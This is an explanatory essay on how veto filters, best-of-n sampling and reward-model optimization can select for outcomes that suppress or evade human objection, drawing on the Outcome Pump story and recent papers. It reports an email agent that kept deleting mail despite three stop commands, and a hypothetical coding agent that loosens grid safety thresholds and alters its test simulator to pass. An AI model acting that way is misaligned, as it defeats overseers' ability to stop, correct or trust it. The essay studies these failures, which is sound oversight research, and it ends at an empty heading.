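# How filtering outcomes through human vetoes selects for suppressed or disabled objection

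## What filtering by veto is, and why silence is ambiguous

Filtering by veto is a way to get acceptable work from a process that nobody fully trusts. The process produces many candidates, people reject the ones they dislike, and the rest go ahead. Committees have long handled draft motions this way. The method suits AI systems particularly well because a model can easily write a hundred drafts.

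Suppose a school asks an AI assistant to draft next year's timetable. The assistant produces 200 drafts, the deputy head and a few teachers strike out every draft they object to, and the school adopts one of those left. The assistant is the *generator*, the process that produces candidates. Its *base distribution* is how often it produces each kind of timetable before review. Some drafts have clashing rooms, some are fine, and perhaps one in a thousand has a fault that no teacher would spot. The deputy head and the teachers are the *overseers*, though in many AI systems a second model replaces the people. An overseer's rejection is a *veto*, and the *acceptance rate* is the fraction of candidates that get through. The staff hardly select at all if they pass 150 of the 200 drafts, but they select strongly if they pass only two, and then it matters what those two have in common.

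Nobody vetoed the surviving timetables, but that is all they certainly have in common. Usually they survived because they are decent. A bad draft that gets through is a *false pass*, and some false passes get through because something about them kept people from objecting. An *objection-suppressing outcome* is one that draws no veto because the overseer was misled, worn down, absent or prevented from objecting. The staff reject the bad drafts they recognise but not the objection-suppressing ones, which therefore make up a larger share of the survivors than of the original drafts. How much larger depends on how rare they were to begin with and how many other drafts the staff reject.

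### The same filter in machine learning

When statisticians cannot sample directly from the distribution they want, they can sample from a simpler one and discard whatever fails a check, a method called *rejection sampling*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the machine-learning use of the term to this method. With a language model, the model generates the candidates and the check is usually a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements to predict how people would score an output. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that maps a prompt and a response to a real number, with higher numbers for better responses to the same prompt. The number may represent what people prefer, or whether mathematics or code is correct.

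In *best-of-n sampling*, the system draws n responses to a prompt, ranks them by score and returns the top one. Nobody explicitly vetoes a response, but the system discards n − 1 of them, so the acceptance rate is one in n. According to Lambert, chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which use extra computation for a single answer. A larger n raises the expected score, with diminishing returns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, warns that a larger n also makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers use the term *overoptimization* when selection is so strong that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

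The effect of filtering depends heavily on whether developers then train the model on the outputs they keep. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so later drafts will contain the same faults at the same rate. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" for a longer procedure, in which developers keep the top-scoring outputs and train the same model further on them. Those outputs, including any faults the filter missed, then shape the next base distribution. In both cases, researchers can measure how far the outputs have moved from the base distribution, usually with *KL divergence*, in units called nats.

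### The Outcome Pump

The clearest example of a veto filter is a fictional one from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI.

In the Outcome Pump story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. The user has an Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, it comes up heads. The pump resets any history with tails, without exerting any force on the coin. Physicists in the story hold that a future containing a reset never happens at all. The pump can also make some outcomes more likely to trigger a reset than others. If it resets 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails, one heads in a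 hundred survives, compared with ninety-nine tails in a hundred, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. If the requested outcome is too improbable, the machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

The Pump does not accept English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, lets the scanners pick out the rest of her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her shattered body away from the centre, which meets the condition the user set.

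As a safeguard against this, the Pump has an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, whatever else the user asked for. The Pump should therefore hardly ever do anything that upsets the user enough to press the button, and the user cannot remember ever having pressed it. Now the user starts to reach for the button, but a falling, flaming beam crushes them before they can press it, so the button triggers no reset.

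The button is close at hand and undoes practically everything, so it is an excellent veto, but it can still fail. In many of the histories in which the building explodes, the user lives for a few more seconds and presses the button, and the Pump erases nearly all of those. In some, a beam falls, as can happen in any burning building, and hits the user before they can press it. Those histories remain. The Pump can't aim the beam; it only removes the neighbouring histories in which the beam missed. Yudkowsky says twice that the device is not sentient, and it doesn't need to be. Somebody who saw only the surviving history would suspect malice, because the beam fell exactly when it could prevent the veto, but selection produces that coincidence without anyone planning it.

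The histories in which a fire crew carries the mother out also survive, since nobody in them wants to press the button. Whether the user ends up in one of these histories or in one where they are under the beam depends on how common each kind was before any resets.

The user's record of never having pressed the button is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the Pump erases almost every history in which the button is pressed, its owner will remember no presses whether the device has worked well for years or has been doing dreadful things to people who couldn't reach the button.

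The button takes up only one paragraph of the post and isn't its main point. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the post is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning how much information it would take to write down what people want. He adds that he deliberately chose an example that isn't an AI, and that he never argued in the post that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values. Most of the text is about trying to patch the wish. For example, if the wisher rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

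Still, the button bears on that argument more than its one paragraph suggests. "Someone pressed the button" is a crude physical condition standing in for what the user cares about, much like "distance from the centre of the building". The button seems to spare the user an endless list of patches, since they can reject a bad outcome on sight instead of describing every one in advance, but an outcome can be bad without anyone pressing the button.

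Readers of the post proposed reversing the default. In one version, the device resets time *unless* a satisfied user types in a long password. A dead user types nothing, so killing the user with a falling beam no longer prevents a reset. The readers found loopholes in this too: a freak stroke that makes the user type the password, a gunman who demands it, or a brain spontaneously rewired to hate the mother. The reader who first proposed the password thought the rewired brain was far less likely than a proper rescue. That seems right, and the password is a real improvement on the button.

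### Five reasons for silence

Philosophers discuss a version of this problem in the theory of tacit consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* retells Simmons's example of a board chairman who asks whether there are any objections while the members sit silent. Simmons holds that the members have consented, provided that they know their consent is in question, have a reasonable period in which to object, know how to object, and can do so reasonably easily. T. R. Edward picks out the last condition in a discussion of the same example. These conditions make it fair to hold the board to its silence, but they do not show that the chairman's plan was good or that the board understood it. An overseer's silence is useful as a filter only if it is evidence about the plan. An overseer's silence can come about in five ways.

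The ordinary one is that nothing is wrong. The timetable works, the teachers can see that it works, and they let it through.

People may also stay silent because they can't see the fault. Suppose a draft puts all the lessons of a pupil who uses a wheelchair on the second floor, but lists the rooms by numbers that don't show the floor. Nobody objects, because nobody knows there is a problem. They lack what Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to act. It is one of their four conditions for effective oversight, along with causal power (the overseer can make a relevant difference), self-control (the overseer can choose an action and follow through) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to reduce the risk). If any one of these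 conditions is not met, a bad plan can go unchallenged.

An overseer may also see the fault and be persuaded that it doesn't matter. The draft might come with a summary that presents a two-hour gap in the pupils' day as time for independent study. It might also give the deputy head Friday afternoons off, which involves no falsehood but gives the deputy head a reason to approve it. Readers of the Outcome Pump discussed a similar problem. One suggested asking only for futures in which the user ends up saying thank you without coercion. Another replied that defining coercion is an enormous job, and that even a rule against manipulating the user's brain except through the senses would allow a powerful argument that the user doesn't really want the mother to live. Persuasion is difficult to rule out because people also change their minds for good reasons, and a filter that treated every change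 of mind as a fault would reject some of the best candidates.

Silence can also mean that the overseer has stopped looking. Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans that the same product shows them. The 97% could reflect inattention, but most of the commands were probably routine, and an attentive user would have approved them anyway. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command, where an approval could not mean that nothing was wrong. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more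 prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts with an automated check, but neither fact is enough to explain so low a rate.

Finally, the overseer may object, or try to, without any effect. The falling beam *prevented* the objection. Sterz and colleagues describe more ordinary cases under the name "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that by default takes no account of what the overseer does. A system can also *ignore* an objection that arrives clearly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. By her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the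 real one was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to save room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began clearing old mail. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to shut it down from the computer it was running on. As with the beam, no hostility was involved; the agent had only lost an instruction.

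Something may also alter the objection on its way, so that a rejected timetable is recorded as approved. *Tampering* is the general name for changing the overseer, or the channel that carries the overseer's feedback, so that the recorded verdict no longer matches the real one.

### Vetoes on proposals and vetoes on results

A teacher who strikes out a draft timetable vetoes a proposal, judging a description before anyone has carried it out. Permission prompts also allow this kind of veto. The Regret Button, like a right to undo, is a veto on a result. Its user judges the real thing, but from inside it and after it may already have affected them. This also changes what a system could gain by interfering.

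One reader of the Outcome Pump story recommended judging proposals instead of results. The genie would describe how it planned to grant the wish, the user would correct it if the description included an exploding building, and the genie would try again. The reader conceded that an inadequate description might hide a fatal loophole, but held that only a malicious genie would produce one. The example of the beam suggests otherwise. If the user keeps rejecting descriptions with visible flaws, the one that finally gets through may have a flaw that doesn't show, even if nobody wrote it to deceive. That would be very bad luck after three attempts, but much less surprising after three thousand.

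## How much a filter can raise the odds of suppressed objection

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write P(x) for the chance that the generator produces an outcome of kind x, P(pass | x) for the chance that such an outcome gets past the overseers, and P(pass) for the acceptance rate. The share of kind x among the survivors is then

P(x | pass) = P(x) × P(pass | x) / P(pass)

P(pass | x) can't exceed 1, so the filter can't multiply the share of any kind of outcome by more than 1 / P(pass). In the school example, if the staff pass 150 of the 200 drafts, the fault that no teacher would spot becomes at most a third more common among the drafts that pass. If they pass only two, it can become 100 times as common, rising from one draft in a thousand to about one in ten.

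Most kinds of outcome stay well below this ceiling because overseers veto some of them, but an outcome that nobody ever vetoes reaches it exactly. The Outcome Pump is an especially bad case because it resets nearly every history. Its acceptance rate is therefore tiny, and the ceiling is so high that it offers almost no protection. The pump tends to break down when the request is too improbable, which is a safety feature.

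### A worked example

In this invented example, 10% of candidates are good, 89.9% are visibly bad and 0.1% suppress objection. In each review, the reviewer vetoes a good candidate 5% of the time and a visibly bad one 99% of the time, but never vetoes one that suppresses objection. The reviews are independent, and a candidate must pass all of them.

| Reviews | Good | Visibly bad | Suppressing | Candidates per survivor |
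|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 90.5% | 8.6% | 1.0% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 98.8% | under 0.01% | 1.2% | 12 |
| 10 | 98.4% | about 0 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 50 | 88.5% | about 0 | 11.5% | 115 |
| 100 | 37.2% | about 0 | 62.8% | 628 |

The first review raises the suppressing share almost tenfold, but it is still well worth doing because it also raises the good share from 10% to over 90%. Three reviews give the best mix. After that, almost no visibly bad candidates remain, so nearly every veto removes a good one. By the hundredth review, only about one candidate in 630 survives, and most survivors are suppressing candidates, the kind the reviewers would least want.

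*Odds Law* (2026), a paper on building reliable systems out of unreliable parts, uses Bayes' rule to show that passing a check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by a fixed ratio, the rate at which the check accepts correct candidates divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the example, each review multiplies the odds that a candidate is good rather than visibly bad by 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. It multiplies the odds that a candidate is good rather than suppressing objection by 0.95 / 1, so those odds fall by 5% each time. They start at 100 to 1, but after enough reviews a suppressing candidate becomes more likely than a good one.

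Let g be the share of good candidates in the base distribution, s the share of suppressing ones, f the chance that one review vetoes a good candidate, and k the number of reviews. After k reviews the ratio of good to suppressing is (g/s)(1 − f)^k. The two are equally common when that ratio is 1, which happens at

k = ln(g/s) / (−ln(1 − f))

With g = 0.1, s = 0.001 and f = 0.05, this is 4.605 / 0.0513, or about 90 reviews.

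### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on the reviewers rejecting some good candidates. If they never do, f is 0 and the ratio stays at 100 to 1 however many reviews there are. The suppressing share then rises to just under 1% as the visibly bad candidates disappear, and stops there. A smaller f also delays the crossover, which comes after about 458 reviews when f is 1% and after 21 when f is 20%. In this model, reviewers who reject more good candidates are therefore more dangerous than lenient ones, provided that both catch the visibly bad candidates.

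The effect also depends on the suppression being nearly perfect. If each new reviewer has a 2% chance of objecting to a suppressing candidate, the crossover moves from 90 reviews to about 148. At 5%, the same chance as for good candidates, the ratio of good to suppressing candidates never changes. At 10%, every review improves the ratio, which reaches about 1,500 to 1 after fifty. A candidate that always misleads one reviewer gets past the whole filter only if it misleads the others too. The falling beam meets this condition more easily than a misleading summary does, since it prevents everybody's objection at once.

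Drawing more candidates doesn't by itself change the proportion of survivors that are good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for a system that generates many answers and submits a random one of those that its check accepts. More candidates make it likelier that something gets accepted, but the chance of submitting a correct answer levels off at the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. With a single review in the example above, 90.5% of the survivors are good whether the generator produces a hundred candidates or a million. The danger comes from a stricter check. A large pool makes a very strict check practical, and people with a million drafts to choose from will usually want one.

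### Rarer suppression

The one-in-a-thousand base rate is a guess, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. Each tenfold drop in the base rate delays the crossover by about 45 reviews. At one in a million, the crossover comes after roughly 224 reviews.

Generating enough candidates is a larger burden than reviewing them. By the ceiling above, suppressing outcomes can't make up half the survivors until the acceptance rate has fallen to twice their base rate. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the generator needs to produce 500 candidates for each survivor, which is easy. At one in a million it needs 500,000, and at one in a billion it needs 500 million. Someone who knows roughly how many candidates a process discards can use this to rule out the worst case without knowing anything about the reviewers.

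Estimating the base rate is harder, because a test of a few thousand outputs will usually contain no example of a one-in-a-million behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address this by measuring how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. They find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. But the method needs some way to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If outcomes get through because overseers fail to recognise them, testers would need a better judge than the overseers, or test cases with planted faults.

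### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The example treats reviews as independent, but real reviews aren't. People who trained together miss the same things, and so do language models. Whether these shared blind spots make things worse depends on what the reviewers agree about.

A single reviewer misses 1% of the visibly bad candidates. If every reviewer misses the same 1%, about 0.9% of all candidates are bad and pass every review, nine times as many as the suppressing ones. Bad candidates of both kinds then make up 14% of the survivors after 10 reviews, 56% after 50 and 94% after 100. They reach half the survivors after about 45 reviews instead of 90. Most of them pass because the reviewers can't see the fault, not because anything has suppressed an objection.

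Now suppose that the reviewers all object to the same 5% of good candidates. The first review removes those, and later reviews remove no more good ones. The good share of the original pool falls from 10% to 9.5% and stays there, so suppressing outcomes never get much above 1% of the survivors. In the original example, good candidates keep being removed because objections are idiosyncratic, and each new reviewer finds a new reason to reject something that the others liked.

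After many reviews, the only candidates left are those to which nobody would object, either because they are uncontroversially good or because they silence everybody. A strict filter is safe if the good ones are much more common, but not if almost any good plan would eventually annoy somebody. The second case seems closer to the truth for timetables.

There is good evidence that language models used as judges share blind spots. Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fool at least six of eight model judges. Letting any one judge veto an answer would still stop some of those, but a majority vote would pass them all. Adding judges raises the share of accepted answers that are correct only if wrong answers don't gain proportionally more from the extra votes than right ones do. Wrong answers did gain more on MATH-500, so adding judges to the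 majority vote lowered that share, but they didn't on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel provides. They made ten judges by running five openly available models with two prompts each, and compared the judges' choices between pairs of responses with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 3.5 for this panel. At that correlation, adding judges can never raise the figure above 5. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors were more alike. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

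The judges chose between two responses, so whenever they erred, they both accepted the worse response and rejected the better one. We therefore can't tell from the correlation which of the two effects described above would dominate in a veto filter. Hossain and colleagues also warn that 3.5 independent judges couldn't simply replace the ten.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) studies reviewers that search for defects, which is closer to a veto. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2% in the defects they found, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Using a different model therefore adds something, though less than one might hope. The measure counts defects that reviewers found, so we can infer little from it about the defects they all missed.

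### Long projects

A long project gives the overseer many chances to object, and if a single objection ends the project, each chance works as another review. A project can face a hundred reviews this way, though few filters review a document that many times. With a 5% chance of an objection at each of 100 moments, only 0.6% of good projects would finish without one. The last row of the table therefore applies to someone who collects only the unopposed projects.

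A rate of 5% is realistic for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user. Experienced users interrupt in about 9%, which would lower the crossover from 90 turns to 49. Many of these interruptions have little to do with bad work, so good projects can attract them by accident. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had already got enough help.

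An interruption in a long Claude Code session usually corrects the work, and the project continues, so the calculation doesn't show that most long sessions are disasters. It applies only when an objection gets the whole project discarded, or when somebody later picks out the uninterrupted projects as the successful ones. Interruptions also cluster, because some users watch closely and others hardly watch at all, so many more projects finish undisturbed than would at a steady 5% rate.

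Long projects also differ from repeated reviews in that a single event can prevent objections at every later moment. Suppose each moment carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that ends all further objection, such as the overseer going on holiday or switching on automatic approval, and that until then the chance of an objection at each moment is still 5%. Among the projects that finish without an objection, the event has happened in about 3% of those with 100 moments and 85% of those with 200. The share reaches half at about 166 moments. The filter also selects for early events, because a project with a later one must first get through more moments when the overseer could object. In the long projects that survive, more than half of these events happened in the first 14 moments.

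### The limit for best-of-n sampling

A similar ceiling applies to best-of-n sampling. An output can be selected only if it is among the n drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n times its base probability. So no output can become more than n times as likely, whatever the judge prefers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, get the same limit from an exact formula that multiplies each output's base probability by two factors. One is at most 1 and shrinks rapidly for outputs that score badly, and the other is between 1 and n.

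At n = 1,000, an output with a base probability of one in a billion stays below one in a million, even if the judge scores it above everything else. A single user has little reason to worry, but a company that answers a billion requests this way might produce up to a thousand of these outputs, compared with about one if it used the first draft each time. The limit gives little protection when the fault is common. If one output in a thousand would fool the judge completely, a draw of 1,000 contains at least one of them 63% of the time.

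The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers treated as the exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With a large n, the system returns the better one almost every time, so its probability roughly doubles. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is very improbable, as long responses from a language model usually are. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to more realistic cases, including judges that give several responses the same score.

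For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats. This is a much weaker guarantee about rare events than the n-times limit, because KL divergence is an average over outputs. A distribution can stay within 5.9 nats of the base and still produce a one-in-a-billion output 31% of the time, if it changes little else. Best-of-n can't do this, since it selects only from candidates drawn from the base distribution, where the output would rarely appear. A training method constrained only by a KL limit could do it in principle.

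### How training and search get past the limit

Repeated training gets past the n-times limit by compounding it. Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, then repeat the process with the trained model. If each imitation is perfect, M rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as a single round of best-of-n^M, so three rounds at n = 1,000 amount to choosing the best of a billion. An output that the judge ranks above all others, but that initially appears once in a billion samples, would appear about once in a million after the first round, once in a thousand after the second, and 63% of the time after the third. Thirty rounds of choosing the better of two outputs would have about the same effect.

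Perfect imitation is a strong assumption, because a model can't learn from examples missing from its training data. If developers train on 10,000 outputs in the first round, an output with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not be among them, so very rare faults may drop out. The more realistic concern is a fault that starts out common enough to appear in every round's data.

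Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model directly towards higher scores, can raise the odds even further under a limit on KL divergence that looks small. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) compares it with best-of-n when that limit grows in proportion to the length of the response. For long responses, and under some simplifying assumptions about the model and the scores, the best policy within a limit of K nats behaves like best-of-n with n = e^K. A limit of 0.05 nats per token (a word-sized piece of text) adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. This corresponds to an n of about 5 × 10^21, which is more responses than any sampler could draw.

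A planner that searches deliberately works out which actions would lead to the highest-scoring outcome and takes them. As long as the planner can bring that outcome about, how often it would have happened by chance no longer matters.

### Choosing an outcome directly

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes but can't write them down exactly, so the agent receives an approximate score, the proxy. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, describe this as a selection model because the agent in effect picks an outcome from an enormous set.

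"Nobody vetoed it" is a proxy of this kind if the designer chooses it in advance and looks only at the result. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss vetoes as such, but one of their examples comes close. A very capable coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and the proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The shutdowns are a sort of automatic objection, and the agent's easiest way to reduce them is to make them harder to trigger.

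The model counts performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two values. The "contemporary value" is the best that an agent can achieve if it knows nothing and acts at random. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The "primordial value" is the best value available from a goal chosen without any information. An agent that pursues such a goal with perfect knowledge of the environment is far worse than the random one, because it will rearrange the world to suit a goal that nobody has.

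The main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain for a capable agent to stay above the threshold. This minimum is a KL divergence multiplied by 1/p. The divergence grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

A simplified case in the paper shows where the product comes from. All outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p piles, and the environment makes only one pile attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know which pile it will be, so to be safe they must make sure that the top-scoring outcome in nearly every pile is acceptable. Each pile requires some bits of information, so the total is roughly that number of bits multiplied by 1/p.

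The proof assumes that the proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the preferences reveal. Finally, it assumes that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to which are good, and that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about an almost identical one.

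The last of these is plainly false of human preferences, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems too pessimistic for broad groups. "The mother is out of the building and unhurt" covers a vast number of exact histories, and an agent that can't bring about one of them can often bring about another. If so, p is much larger for the group than for any single history, and the designer needs far less information.

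The size of the requirement is also uncertain. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem concerns the information needed to find *some* acceptable outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to specify one in full. Suppose one outcome in a million is acceptable, p is also one in a million, and the designer wants an acceptable result 90% of the time. The simplified case then requires about 17.5 million bits, or roughly two megabytes. Reaching terabytes would take much more extreme numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones.

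Aouad and colleagues start from a similar model and reach a milder conclusion. They give each response an independent value from a bell curve and let the designer learn about those values from M comparisons between pairs. With a limit of K nats on the divergence from the base distribution, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M, a pattern that also fits their experiments with language models. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization is wasted, but in their theoretical model it doesn't lead to catastrophe. The conclusions differ because the two models make different assumptions about outcomes on which the designer has no information. Aouad and colleagues assume these are on average as good as the base distribution, which suits a chatbot choosing between ordinary drafts. Marklund and colleagues assume they are far worse than leaving things alone,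 which suits an agent that can reshape its surroundings.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, even in the pessimistic model and however little information the designer can supply, weakly optimizing some proxy beats the contemporary value, provided the agent stays close enough to the uninformed policies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Best-of-n with a moderate n is a practical way to limit optimization like this, because most of its behaviour still comes from the base distribution.

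The catastrophe theorem also doesn't cover a designer who keeps revising the proxy while the agent works, though the paper suggests such revision as a possible remedy. An overseer who watches the energy grid and objects when the thresholds change is revising the proxy in this way. Whether this helps depends on whether the agent can also affect what the overseer sees.

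## Best-of-n selection against a learned judge

In most experiments on best-of-n sampling, the judge is a fixed reward model that scores finished answers, so the generator can't affect it. Strong selection against such a judge can still make the chosen answers worse, because the answers it overrates tend to collect at the top of the ranking.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose half of a generator's drafts are worth 50 points and half are worth 60. A judge scores each draft at its true value plus an error of −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely. The judge is right on average, but a draft can score 70 only if it is worth 60 and the judge overrates it by 10. In a large enough pool, the top score is almost certainly 70, so the winning draft is overrated by 10 points.

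*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's worth. So far the result is only disappointing, because the winning draft is worth less than its score but is still worth 60 points, and no better draft was available.

Now suppose one in a hundred of the 50-point drafts, or one in 200 of all drafts, has a feature the judge greatly overvalues, such as a very confident summary, and scores 80. The other drafts have the same errors as before.

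| Drafts (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 69.0 | 58.8 |
| 100 | 73.9 | 56.1 |
| 1,000 | 79.9 | 50.1 |

Choosing from ten drafts helps, because the pool usually contains a 60-point draft with a high score and rarely contains an 80. With a hundred drafts, an 80 turns up 39% of the time. With a thousand, one is almost always there, and the winner is worse than a draft picked at random. Someone watching only the scores would see steady improvement.

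The harm therefore depends on which drafts the judge's large errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a judge that adds the same amount to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly.

### The first scaling laws

To measure the rise and fall on real language models, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The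 researchers then selected answers with a proxy while tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gains come at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults reduce them. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The decline is slow relative to the number of samples, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at n = 100, the formula predicts that the gain would reach zero at an n of about five million. That is far outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested, but there is some reason to trust the formula beyond their data. They chose it after seeing results up to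 n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so the same KL divergence can correspond to quite different amounts of overoptimization under the two methods. The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty during training helped no more than stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

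As proxy size grew, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. The size of the generator made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

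Gao and colleagues also worked out how much of this the simple winner's curse can explain. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the average quality of answers with a given score rises linearly with the score. If their spreads are also equal, half of any extra score reflects higher quality. The best of 100 answers then has a score 3.5 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of quality, but its quality is only 1.8 units above. A perfect judge would have picked an answer 2.5 units above. The error therefore reduces the gain from selection but never makes quality fall. Quality did fall in the experiments, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well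 past the point where it helps.

### What a synthetic judge can't show

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. This rise in proxy score and fall in gold score is a small example of overoptimization. But at n = 30,000, the selected answer described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water into its cavity, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

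Most people would surely prefer the sponge. The experiment counts the pothole as an improvement because it treats the gold model's judgments as the truth, so it can't detect the gold model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gap between the proxy and its labels, and that the labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when people choose an answer that only *appears* to do what they asked.

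That second gap matters more for filtering by veto, where the danger is an outcome that the overseers themselves would let through. The curves show how a copy of a judge fails under selection, but not how often selection finds answers that fool the original. Gao and colleagues also doubted that their GPT-3-generation models could deliberately manipulate a judge, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that can.

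### When quality has to fall

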